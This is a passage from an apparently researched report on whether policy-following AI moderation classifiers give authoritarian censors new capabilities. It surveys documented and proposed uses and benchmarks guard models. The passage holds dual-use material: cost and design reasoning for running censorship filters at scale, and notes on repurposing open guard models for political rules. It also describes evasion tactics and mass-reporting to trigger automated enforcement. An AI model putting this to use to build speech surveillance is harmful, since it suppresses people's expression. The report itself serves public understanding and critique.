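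Yang tested the idea on Chinese censorship. The fullest public account is by the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. He describes how Yang took 10 million Weibo posts and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. In simulations, adding more domestic posts to the training data, even in large quantities, made only a negligible difference. Adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved accuracy significantly. Yang summarizes the finding in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* as accuracy falling when repression increases, especially during political crises. In a crisis, people suddenly start saying things they had kept to themselves, and the classifier's training data contains few similar posts.

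A policy-following classifier needs no labelled examples of the forbidden speech, so the shortage should hurt it much less. This is an inference, since Yang's experiment tested models that learn from examples, but his Twitter result supports it. A language model trained on the open internet has already learned from arguments about corruption, strikes and elections in many countries, so its provider has in effect added the foreign data before the censor downloads the model.

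The escape is less complete if the model itself learned from censored text. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared word embeddings, which represent each word as numbers based on the words that appear near it, from two Chinese encyclopedias. Embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, which is censored, linked concepts such as democracy and collective action to very different adjectives from those trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia. Baidu Baike also has over 27 million entries, compared with about 1.3 million in Chinese-language Wikipedia, according to *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024).

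Controls that developers add later can also cause trouble. Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused or gave wrong answers when she used it to analyse some Chinese legal documents. She suggested that a government could undermine its own surveillance and censorship by relying on domestic AI that handles politics badly. A regime that trusts only domestic models would therefore keep some of the data problem, most of which it might avoid by using a foreign open-weight model.

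Local knowledge is harder to import. Law notes that political talk inside China often differs sharply from Chinese-language posts on Western platforms, and cites simulations in which foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. This view is less favorable to the censor than Farrell's, but both could be right if foreign data corrects only part of the bias. Untrained general models scored poorly in tests by Yadav and colleagues, as did the written policy in Xiaohongshu's tests. These results also suggest that local knowledge is hard to import.

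A written policy probably makes up for a lack of labels better than a lack of knowledge. Somebody still has to notice a new scandal and recognise how people are talking about it before an official can add it to the policy.

### The calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes a more general argument, called the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Any system that predicts who or what is dangerous needs a threshold. A low threshold flags many innocent people, who resent it, while a high one lets real opponents escape notice. Better software can reduce the errors, but officials still have to choose which kind they prefer.

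The argument depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people or content in the category the system is meant to detect. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with 99% accuracy. If this means that it flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else, it will flag all or nearly all of the ten. It will also flag about 10,000 people who are not threats, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

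A lower error rate would change this arithmetic, so their claim that no amount of processing power can change it is too strong. But for half the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure such a rate with so few real threats to test it on.

Posts that break a rule are much more common than people who threaten a regime. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1% of posts break the policy, and that the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable posts.

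| | Searching a million people | Filtering a million posts |
|---|---|---|
| In the target category | 10 | 10,000 |
| Correctly flagged | about 10 | 9,000 |
| Missed | about 0 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct (precision) | about 0.1% | about 48% |

The number of false alarms is almost identical. Precision is hundreds of times higher for posts because there are far more violations to find, even though this classifier misses a tenth of them. The advantage shrinks when the rule is narrow, and precision falls to about 8% if only one post in a thousand breaks the policy.

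On the platform with 100 million posts a day, the classifier would flag 1.89 million of them at the 1% base rate. Checking each one for ten seconds would take reviewers 5,250 hours, or about 660 shifts. That is a large staff, but about 2% of the 35,000 people needed to read every post. Alternatively, GPT-6.2 Astra could recheck the flagged posts for about $32,000 a day. If it had the same error rates as the first model and made its mistakes independently, about 99% of the posts flagged twice would be real violations. In practice, both models will probably misclassify the same ambiguous posts, so the true figure would be lower.

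A classifier such as CoPE, which answers only 0 or 1, has no numerical threshold to adjust, so its deployer changes how much it flags by rewording the policy. Replacing "flag calls to join a protest" with "flag any mention of a protest", for example, works like lowering a threshold. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control around sensitive dates and later loosens it abruptly. A written policy makes this easy, since an official can widen a rule for the week of an anniversary and then restore the old wording.

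### What a mistake costs the regime

Anastasopoulos and Lian count wrongly flagged posts among the errors that build up grievances, but concede that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule where it filters content with predictable cues. Their best examples of backlash involve systems that classify people rather than posts. During China's zero-COVID period, a phone app gave each person a health code, and a red code could confine them to their home. Users complained of mistaken red codes and no workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

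Deleting a post harms its author much less than detaining them, and the author may not even notice. Batke and Edelson report that by 2012 Weibo was hiding some posts from everyone except their authors, and that WeChat stopped telling users about censored messages in 2016. Hiding a harmless complaint about a train delay causes a ministry almost no trouble, while detaining the person who complained takes police time and angers a family.

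Deleting harmless posts may even help a government. Zirui Yang proposes a "normalization" effect, summarised in PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff*, in which people come to see censorship as routine and object to it less when it spreads beyond obvious political threats to ordinary subjects. If that is right, a classifier that wrongly flags many harmless posts is less of a problem for a censor than the calibration dilemma implies.

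Platforms have more reason to worry about false positives, because users leave a service that keeps removing their posts. Blake Miller, whom Batke and Edelson quote, studied censored posts and internal chat logs from Weibo and found that platforms disobey government directives when doing so keeps users engaged. The government also loses information when posts are wrongly deleted. Green and colleagues write that the Chinese Communist Party often permits limited discussion of local corruption and doesn't consider total control desirable. A government could keep private copies of everything it hides, but it will learn less and less from them if people stop writing frankly.

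The comparison with wrongly accused people applies again once a state uses flagged posts to find the people who wrote them. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, tested a commercial censorship system from a leading Chinese internet company and found a notable gap between its decisions and those of human-led censorship. They concluded that its main strength was in profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. If the police followed up every flag in the example above, they would be investigating people over 990,000 acceptable posts a day. A state that wants to punish people for their posts needs a much more selective second step, and the calibration dilemma applies in full to that step.

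### Coded language

Users also change how they write once they learn what a filter catches. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, surveyed 526 Weibo users and documented both self-censorship and various ways of evading the censors. Homophones were popular because many Chinese characters share a sound. Users briefly wrote "government" (zhèngfǔ) with characters that sound the same but mean "totally rotten", until censors banned those too. As late as 2015, posts with homophones survived three times as long as similar posts without them, according to Batke and Edelson. By 2021 Baidu and Tencent were checking for homophones, which largely ended the advantage.

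Clever phrasing gets past a word list more easily than past a human reader, and a language model falls somewhere between the two. In "totally rotten has raised taxes again", a model can use the rest of the sentence to work out what "totally rotten" refers to. A policy can also describe an idea instead of a word, for example "flag jokes about how long the leader intends to live, however indirect". Law describes a case where this matters. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and lifespans of 150 years. Soon afterwards, a WeChat user found that a joking message about "immortality" never reached a colleague. A filter that blocks the word would presumably also stop fans from discussing a fantasy novel, whereas a classifier could in principle tell the joke from the fans' discussion.

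Law argues that AI cannot censor ideas it has never read. This is nearly true of a classifier that depends on past examples, but a policy-following model can sometimes recognise a new joke from a description of its subject. It has more difficulty when the meaning depends entirely on shared context. In November 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper. A post that says "I bought some white paper today" may be about the protests or about printer paper, and even a well-informed reviewer would have to guess. Once an official adds white paper to the policy, the classifier can flag such posts, along with many that have nothing to do with the protests.

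A new code therefore still delays deletion, though perhaps by hours instead of weeks. Hours can matter when people are deciding whether to protest in the street, and they may do so even if posts are deleted promptly. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that the movement against lockdowns grew for months despite extensive censorship and surveillance.

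### Censors who shirk, leak or refuse

A classifier applies the same policy at any hour, while human reviewers get bored and some sympathise with what they read. Nikolai Chernyshevsky wrote the novel *What Is to Be Done?* in a tsarist prison, and in 1863 it got past both the prison's censor and a publication censor. It went on to inspire a generation of revolutionaries, including Lenin.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues more broadly in an essay Truex quotes that AI would remove a restraint on autocracies. They currently need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. This is plausible for violence against crowds but less so for online censorship. Companies in China have found people to do the work for below-average pay, and only about 1% of the job advertisements in the Open Technology Fund's research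 required party membership. The job descriptions present political censorship as an ordinary office task. If conscience were a serious obstacle, employers would presumably have to pay extra or test for loyalty.

Shirking, by companies as well as individual reviewers, is probably the bigger loss for a censor. Roberts told Truex that AI could ease this principal-agent problem, in which the people who carry out an order have different interests from whoever gave it. A reviewer may skip difficult posts to meet a quota, and a platform may leave popular posts up for a few extra hours, as Miller found. A classifier removes the reviewer's discretion but not the platform's, because the platform still writes the policy and decides what to do with the flags. The state needs inspections to catch shirking by platforms. In 2020 China's internet regulator hired a research institute to build a system that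 posts illicit material on commercial platforms and tests their responses, according to Batke and Edelson.

Having fewer human reviewers also means having fewer witnesses. Outsiders know about the daily quota of 10,000 items because a reviewer described it to an interviewer. But an explicit policy is a record of what a censor forbids, and one employee can copy it in a few seconds. It would reveal more than a keyword list because it would include the aims and exceptions as well as the words. A government that keeps its rules vague so that companies will delete too much may dislike having them written down, but a classifier works best with clear rules.

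The remaining discretion belongs to a few policy writers with their own interests. Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that Chinese officials have reason to suppress bad news before it reaches their superiors. Hiding a county's problems would once have required thousands of reviewers to cooperate, and some would have let complaints through out of carelessness or anger. With a policy-following classifier, a county official could add one line to the policy that flags complaints about the county, and the population would appear content to the central government.

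## What is known about governments and companies using language models to police speech?

Most public evidence about use comes from leaked files, product descriptions, job advertisements and AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. Some of these sources are much weaker evidence than others, so it helps to grade the cases as documented uses, in which somebody ran a system on real speech; systems in development, which somebody was building or testing; and proposals, which are only plans, sales pitches or requests for a design. The kind of software in a system also matters, because officials and journalists use the word "AI" for anything from a traffic filter to a chatbot.

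### A prompt on an unsecured server

The closest known match to a written censorship policy for a language model became public in March 2025. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found hundreds of gigabytes of data on an unsecured server in China linked to Baidu, which runs one of the country's largest search engines. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, analysed a small part of it. The files contain articles published between roughly February and December 2024, each paired with the same instruction to a language model.

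The instruction gives the model the role of "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management". The model has to analyse the whole article and assign it to one of 38 categories. Many are mundane, such as culture and sports. The three with the highest priority are military information, social developments and current affairs. Social developments include emergencies, social problems and "livelihood contradictions", meaning disputes over people's living conditions. Taiwan's political situation, listed under current affairs, is the only explicit example in the list.

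The prompt is a policy given as input, as with CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard, because it contains the rules and accompanies each article. The China Media Project found that anyone can paste the prompt and an article into a general chatbot, such as Baidu's Ernie Bot, and get back a category in a format that other software can read. A user could add a 39th category by typing another line in the prompt.

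Unlike a moderation policy, the prompt sorts articles by subject, not by whether they break a rule. It also makes no distinction between articles that help the government and those that embarrass it. The military category included a since-deleted article that called the region around North Korea a "powder keg", but also a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers that matched an official media campaign. Other articles in the priority categories concerned a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses and advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. Somebody would still have to decide what to do about each article, and the published analyses contain no record of such decisions. At least two of the articles are no longer online, but whoever deleted them may never have seen the labels.

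The categories also overlap. Articles about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both social developments and current affairs. A team that, like CoPE's developers, wanted consistent labels would have rewritten the category descriptions.

Nobody has established who built the dataset. The China Media Project could not confirm that it came from Baidu, and asks whether the company devised the categories or a regulator imposed them. It still concludes in the same article that the data "strongly suggests" that Baidu is automating work that tens of thousands of people used to do. The server's location is weak evidence for this, because Baidu sells cloud services and a customer could have stored the files there.

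The size of the dataset doesn't point to a large organisation either, since a contractor with a handful of staff could have handled it. Global Voices reports that it contains 133,000 pieces of content and prompts, totalling 300 gigabytes. If a prompt and an article together average 2,000 tokens, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model could sort all of them for about $20 at the standard price used in the cost example above.

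The stated purpose, public opinion monitoring, is an established industry in China. It grew out of a 2007 scandal, when parents searching for missing children exposed brick kilns in Shanxi province that held more than 400 workers in slave-like conditions. Anger spread online faster than officials could contain it, and state media, universities and private companies then began selling reports on what people were saying. By 2013, according to a newspaper report cited by the China Media Project, local governments made up 57% of the clients. Corporate brands also bought the reports. A client might respond to one by having posts deleted, preparing a public statement or fixing the problem. The China Media Project thinks the dataset's priorities fit the state's interests better than commercial ones, which seems right because military information is at the top of the list.

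Global Voices discusses the dataset alongside Chinese chatbots that developers train to censor their own answers, while the China Media Project describes it as data labelling, in which people or machines tag text for training another model. The word "annotator" in the prompt supports the second interpretation. If that interpretation is correct, the language model may have been replacing the people who label examples for an older kind of classifier, which would do the monitoring. The evidence supports a grade of development, because somebody wrote a policy for large-scale use but no public evidence connects it to the removal of any post.

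### Censorship as a product

More is publicly known about systems that Chinese companies advertise. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examined corporate filings, procurement documents, job postings and the products themselves. Chinese law makes platforms responsible for what their users post, so small companies need censorship tools, and the largest companies sell their own.

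Baidu sells a Content Censoring Platform, which screens text, images, audio, video and live streams. The software estimates how likely an item is to violate the rules and, depending on the result, blocks it, slows its spread or queues it for human review. Users who break the rules repeatedly accumulate risk scores. A companion product, the Human–Machine Review Platform, organises the reviewers' work. It logs every decision with a tag for the policy involved, and engineers use the reviewers' corrections to train the models further. Both products use Baidu's Ernie models. Customers can install the screening software on their own servers, which makes it easier for state-linked organisations to buy.

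Tencent, the owner of WeChat, uses a platform called Tianyu to moderate its own services and sells it to smaller internet and media companies. Another Tencent system can check employees' group chats, nicknames and internal announcements in workplace software for prohibited content. Ryan and colleagues name ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a third seller in their summary, but their chapter on censorship describes only how ByteDance screens posts on Douyin, its Chinese video app, and doesn't identify a product for other firms.

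Customers can adjust these tools to some extent. Baidu's buyers, for example, can assemble different checks for live streams and forum posts. But Baidu sets the main categories the study describes: pornography, prohibited content, advertising abuse and material that causes disgust. Ryan and colleagues do not describe customers writing new rules in ordinary language for the model to apply. The product therefore looks more like a classifier with fixed categories and adjustable settings, even though it partly relies on language models. That would suit most buyers, because a small Chinese platform mainly wants to avoid trouble with the regulator, and Baidu probably knows better than its customers what the regulator will punish.

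Smaller firms also compete in this market. Eefung, a company in Changsha, sells monitoring software called Eagle Eye and Eagle Strike to governments and businesses, and advertises that it makes analysts who write public-opinion reports more than ten times as efficient. The Washington Times (2025) reports that leaked work logs from TopSec, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, indicate that it probably helped with content moderation for internet censorship. That account describes private firms working for the authorities but does not mention a language model.

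Tencent's use of its tools and the sale of Baidu's tools count as documented use. How well the tools work is much less certain, because most details come from the sellers, who have good reason to exaggerate what their software can catch.

Job advertisements are better evidence of the software's limits, since companies rarely advertise for people they don't need. Ryan and colleagues sampled 100 advertisements for content reviewers that Chinese companies posted in 2025. Most asked for little more than a bachelor's degree, basic computer skills and the ability to follow detailed guidelines, and the most common salary was between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). But employers also wanted "political acumen" and a strong sense of which news was sensitive. They expected reviewers to report new slang, coded references and the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve the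 software.

Managers earned more, most commonly 10,000 to 20,000 yuan. The advertisements for these jobs listed knowledge of databases and system design, and the work included making the software faster and more accurate. Law describes the same division of labour, in which software does the first scan and people make the final decision in ambiguous cases. The advertisements cannot show how many reviewers Chinese companies still employ, or whether the number is falling.

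### Minority languages and religion

Some of the advertised jobs required Uyghur or Tibetan. Ryan and colleagues explain that companies may need reviewers who speak them to look for dissent, calls for cultural autonomy or unregulated religious activity. Commercial models, including DeepSeek's, handle these languages poorly because there are too few speakers to make a better model profitable.

In 2023 China's Ministry of Education set up a state-funded laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. One of its declared aims is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would find topics, track trends and issue early warnings. The laboratory also wants to analyse posts from countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. On its website, it openly describes its political purpose as maintaining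 national stability and ethnic unity. The platform is best classed as in development, since the laboratory describes it as a goal.

China's Ethnic Unity Law, which came into force in 2026, has increased the demand for such tools. It forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, and claims to cover people outside China. In *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez argues that AI cannot yet police the law as well as many people assume. Models Lopez tested still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian, which suggests that developers have put little effort into those languages. However, a model that writes hate speech might still recognise it when asked to classify it.

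A government can restrict religious speech without a language model, as Russia does. *Internet censorship and freedom of religion or belief* reports that most of the religious websites that Russians can no longer open are on a public registry of sites that internet providers must block. A few others are unreachable without being listed, possibly because a traffic filter is blocking them. An official needs only a list to block a few hundred known websites, but a language model becomes useful when the target is a remark that anybody might make anywhere. For religious speech, the evidence on this kind of policing is a proposal that OpenAI came across.

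### What people asked ChatGPT to help build

OpenAI publishes reports on accounts it bans for misuse, and four of them describe people in China seeking tools to monitor speech. OpenAI did not see its own models doing the monitoring in any of the four. The users wanted help with related work, such as writing code, proposals and reports.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes the most advanced of these projects. A group of accounts used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". The tool was supposed to read posts on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and find discussions of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The pitches claimed that its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United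 Kingdom. One account also used ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to be for the tool. OpenAI could not verify the claims or tell whether anyone had put the code into service, so the case is evidence of development, not of use. Axios reported that OpenAI closed the accounts, citing its ban on using AI for communications surveillance.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who asked for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan six platforms, including X, Facebook and TikTok, for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Ethnic, religious and political content includes a great deal of ordinary conversation. As described, the probe would collect speech because of its subject, much like the dataset on the Baidu-linked server. The probe remains a proposal, since the user asked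 only for documents and OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used it.

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports another proposal, in which users whose vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system asked ChatGPT to outline software that would automatically collect "harmful" information posted by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out risk notifications. ChatGPT answered part of the request, giving about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but offered no ideas for collecting the posts.

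The most detailed account, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. One report claimed that 300 people in a single province worked on these operations. The reports also mentioned using AI, mainly open-weight models that the teams ran themselves, for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which detects objects in images.

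OpenAI could not confirm those experiments. Other parts of the reports matched what its investigators found online, including a rare hashtag from a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister, so the user probably knew about real operations. That makes the claims about AI more credible, although officials who write monthly reports may exaggerate how modern their unit is. Since the user described the models as an experiment, "development" is the safest grade.

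The same reports describe a way to censor people with someone else's moderation system. Operators claimed to have posted abusive replies to Hui Bo, a dissident on X, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers, hoping to trigger the platform's automatic enforcement. OpenAI could not confirm that they had sent the complaints, but X was restricting Hui's account in late November 2025. If the operators' claims are true, they suppressed speech on a foreign platform without running a classifier or writing its policy.

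All four reports focus at least partly on platforms outside the Chinese government's direct control, where its officials cannot delete posts. Flags from these tools are therefore mainly useful for finding people or organising harassment. The reports are also a biased sample because they cover only people who used an American chatbot despite the risk of being watched. OpenAI describes the cases in its October 2025 report as a limited snapshot of individual use.

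### Filters that don't read posts

The best evidence of Chinese censorship technology in other countries comes from a leak of more than 100,000 internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) describes a nearly year-long investigation involving journalists, Amnesty International, the Tor Project and InterSecLab, a research group. According to Tong and Cai's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (2025), Geedge's technology went to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. The developers of Lantern, a tool for getting around censorship, summarise InterSecLab's 76-page report and add an unnamed fifth country.

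Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, inspects the data passing through a country's network. According to Lantern, it combines this inspection with monitoring of mobile subscribers and machine-learning models that classify traffic. Such a model might recognise traffic from a VPN, a service that hides which websites someone visits, by the size and timing of the packets, without having to understand any text. According to Law's account of the leak, the system also scores behaviour and marks certain users as suspicious. Human analysts then review the alerts and adjust the sensitivity, so they face the calibration dilemma.

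The Geedge leak documents the use of censorship software, but not of a language model that polices posts. Customers bought rules about websites, apps and connections. Geedge tailored these rules to each region, so customised censorship was for sale before policy-following classifiers existed. On an encrypted service, this kind of filter can usually block the whole service but cannot single out one post about a minister.

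Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, already searches for banned content automatically. According to The Bell's *AI-powered internet censorship*, documents obtained by the newspaper Kommersant suggest that the system can find copies of banned material and judge whether an author's opinion is positive, negative or neutral. In 2023, it typically took three hours after publication to identify unlawful content. The regulator wanted to use AI to reduce that to two hours in 2024 and one hour by the end of 2026, and to cut the error rate from 20% to 10%.

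CyberInsider reports that neural networks already help Roskomnadzor scan text, video and audio. This is enough to grade automated scanning as documented, but it doesn't establish that the regulator uses a language model, because a neural network can be a small model trained for one task. Roskomnadzor publishes no accuracy figures, but in setting its private targets it planned for an error in one case in five and would have been satisfied with one in ten.

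www1.ru's *RKN to Force AI to Filter Internet Traffic* (2026) reports that the regulator also plans to filter internet traffic with machine learning, spending 2.27 billion rubles on a system to be developed and introduced during 2026. The system would add to equipment that Roskomnadzor already controls inside internet providers' networks. With the existing system, Russia was already able to restrict hundreds of VPNs and more than a million websites in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *AI traffic filtering raises risks for foreign crypto platforms in Russia*. On this evidence, the machine-learning upgrade is still a proposal. Like Geedge's gateway, it would help the state block connections but would not replace people who read posts.

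### Laws, libraries and workplace chat

Governments can also leave the choice of software to platforms. In its 2023 survey of internet freedom, Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, counted at least 21 countries whose laws required or encouraged platforms to use machine learning to remove political, social or religious speech that the authorities disliked. The count doesn't show which software the platforms chose, and they could satisfy many of these laws with a fixed-taxonomy classifier or a collection of known images.

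The clearest documented case of officials using a language model to apply a written rule and remove particular works comes from a democracy. In 2023 Iowa passed a law that required schools to remove library books describing sex acts. Popular Science reported that August that administrators in the Mason City school district had listed frequently challenged books and asked ChatGPT whether each one described a sex act. The district removed 19 books. One administrator said the staff wanted a defensible process because they had to comply with the law but had no time to read every book.

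The administrators' question to ChatGPT was a one-sentence policy, but they didn't supply the books' text, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about each title during training, including reviews and arguments about whether schools should ban it. A famous novel known as controversial could easily be judged more harshly than an obscure one with more explicit scenes. A policy-following classifier that received the books' pages would avoid that problem, though it would still apply the legislature's rule without considering a book's merit. The district at least made its decisions in public, and parents could look up which titles were missing.

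In 2022, The Intercept reported that internal Amazon documents listed words that a planned staff chat app would block, including "union", "grievance" and "living wage". Amazon replied that it had not approved the program and had no plans to screen many of those words. The proposed filter relied on a word list rather than a language model, so it would have missed talk of "getting organised" and blocked a message about a credit union. A manager with a policy-following classifier could instead ask for "any message that encourages colleagues to act together over pay". Tencent already sells a workplace feature that automatically checks staff messages.

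### Which models appear in these cases

| Case | Model or method named | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset on a Baidu-linked server | None; the prompt works in Ernie Bot | Development |
| Baidu's censorship platforms | Ernie | Documented use, mostly on Baidu's word |
| Tencent's censorship platforms | Tencent's own AI, type unspecified | Documented use, mostly on Tencent's word |
| Minzu University's opinion platform | The laboratory's own language models | Development |
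| "Qianyue" assistant | Llama 3.1 8B | Development |
| Social media "probe" | None | Proposal |
| Tool for watching "key persons" | None | Proposal |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 | Development, unconfirmed |
| Geedge's exported gateway | Traffic classifiers | Documented use, no language model |
| Roskomnadzor's content scanning | Neural networks, type unspecified | Documented use |
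| Roskomnadzor's new traffic filter | Machine learning, type unspecified | Proposal |
| Mason City school district | ChatGPT | Documented use |
| Amazon's staff chat app | Word list | Proposal, no language model |

None of these cases is known to involve CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard, partly because OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard only in October 2025, after most of the events. The people in these cases also had little need for a specialised classifier when they could prompt a general model.

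But the absence of either name is weak evidence that no censor uses them, since a provider gets no record when someone runs its model on their own computer. The Qianyue tool's code ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, through Ollama, a program for using such models locally. OpenAI learned which model the tool used only because the operator happened to paste the code into ChatGPT to fix it.

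## Does releasing these classifiers give censors something they lacked?

The developers of the Qianyue tool wanted to monitor talk about Chinese politics on foreign platforms, and they built it around a free general-purpose model from Meta. Their choice illustrates the substitution argument, which holds that releasing a policy-following classifier changes little if a censor can do the same work with something else. The argument addresses only how much difference a release makes, not the moral question of whether a provider is excused because someone else would supply the tool.

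### What a censor can use instead

A censor can put a policy into the prompt of any general open-weight model, or pay for a ready-made service such as Baidu's. A censor can also use a guard model, a classifier that screens users' questions to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. Some guard models already have political categories.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in September 2025, is a moderation classifier that anyone may use and modify. The smallest of its three sizes has only 0.6 billion parameters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists "Politically Sensitive Topics" among nine categories of unsafe content, but defines the category more narrowly than its name suggests. It covers the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where this could deceive the public or harm society. True criticism of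 a minister is therefore safe under the definition. But the model cannot check whether a claim is true, so what it flags in practice depends on its 1.19 million training examples, many of which other Qwen models labelled.

A censor with a different list of forbidden subjects would find Qwen3Guard hard to redirect. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave it custom rules for the behaviour of AI agents, and the two larger versions caught only about 27% of the violations. On a second test, of conversations with custom rules, they caught about 2%. Retraining on 10,939 examples of rules and violations raised the middle-sized version's accuracy on the first test from 59% to 89%. Several of the researchers work at China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. The team was building a safeguard for AI agents, not a filter for posts, but the work shows how little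 data a competent laboratory needs to turn a classifier with fixed categories into one that follows custom rules.

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, offers something closer to a ready-made political filter. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models for text and images that accepts new rules at any time and has a default policy for deployers who write none. The default forbids "political advocacy, rumors, unrest, historical distortion, or attacks on political figures". Unlike Qwen3Guard's definition, this one doesn't require the content to be false, so it would cover an ordinary election leaflet.

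Other guard models have political rules under less obvious names. The default categories in Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) include "Social Disruption", which covers incitement to "illegal assemblies". In a country that rarely permits demonstrations, that could include an invitation to a peaceful one. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes an open platform that lets the deployer switch categories, including political content, on or off with each request and set the filter's sensitivity. Its example is a creative-writing site that turns the political filter off, but a deployer can use the same setting to turn it on.

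### What a dedicated classifier adds

Censors have so many substitutes that a policy-following classifier helps them only if it is more accurate, faster, smaller or easier to use than those. *YuFeng-XGuard* compares two such classifiers with general models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. One test added new rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. The other widened or narrowed existing rules. Each general model was tested twice on both, once answering immediately and once reasoning first.

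| Model | Kind | F1, new rules | F1, changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Policy-following | 77% | 67% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Policy-following | 91% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B, immediate answer | General | 49% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | General | 92% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B, immediate answer | General | 81% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | General | 95% | 77% |

The larger general model scored higher than both dedicated classifiers when it reasoned first. Alibaba made the tests and most of the models, so the low scores for OpenAI's classifier deserve some caution. But Alibaba had no reason to understate its own guard model's accuracy, and on accuracy these results strongly support the substitution argument.

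They also show that YuFeng-XGuard, a dedicated model, can give its verdict in the first token it writes, while a general model of the same size does badly unless it reasons. The dedicated model is therefore cheaper to run. In the earlier example of a platform with 100 million posts a day, a general model that wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each post would cost $38,250 a day, against about $8,300 for a model that answers with a single digit at the same prices per token.

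Reasoning also takes time. SingGuard needs 0.43 seconds per item when it answers directly and 7.28 seconds when it checks the rules one by one. A mixed mode, which reasons only when the first answer is uncertain, takes 0.67 seconds and is almost as accurate as full reasoning. Li and colleagues found that DynaGuard's reasoning made it three to four times slower than models that don't reason. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that CoPE answers in under 0.2 seconds on a data-centre chip. They consider speed essential because a platform with a slow classifier must either delay posts, which annoys users, or let harmful posts circulate before checking them. A government may care less about annoying users and can order platforms to hold every post for ten seconds, so speed probably matters more to companies than to governments, except in live chat and streaming.

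CoPE runs on a single graphics card, so a censor who can't afford a rack of chips could still use it. Its scores were mostly level with or above those of the far larger GPT-4o. For a small censor, Llama 3.1 8B is a more useful comparison, because it is about as large as CoPE and is the model in the Qianyue tool. In the toxicity test, two-thirds of the posts that Llama flagged broke no rule, compared with about one in fourteen of those that CoPE flagged. An office that had to check each flag by hand would therefore spend much less time on false alarms with CoPE.

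That comparison makes the dedicated model look better than it should, however, because Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, roughly matched YuFeng-XGuard when it reasoned before answering. The accuracy advantage may therefore be temporary, since each new generation of general models gives a censor a better substitute. *PolicyMem* (2026) offers some evidence that it could last, because a specialised model with 3 billion parameters detected violations better than a prompted general model with 72 billion. But the specialised model stores a learned representation of each policy instead of processing the policy's text every time, so adding a rule probably takes more work than writing a sentence.

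None of these comparisons used repressive rules. The nearest is a part of Bai and colleagues' test that adds rules forbidding content their default policy allows, though the examples they give concern subjects such as sport, health and finance. SingGuard, the dedicated model, caught 57% of this content at its best, only slightly more than the 52% caught by the best general model, Qwen3-32B with reasoning. A smaller general model that handles images caught 38%.

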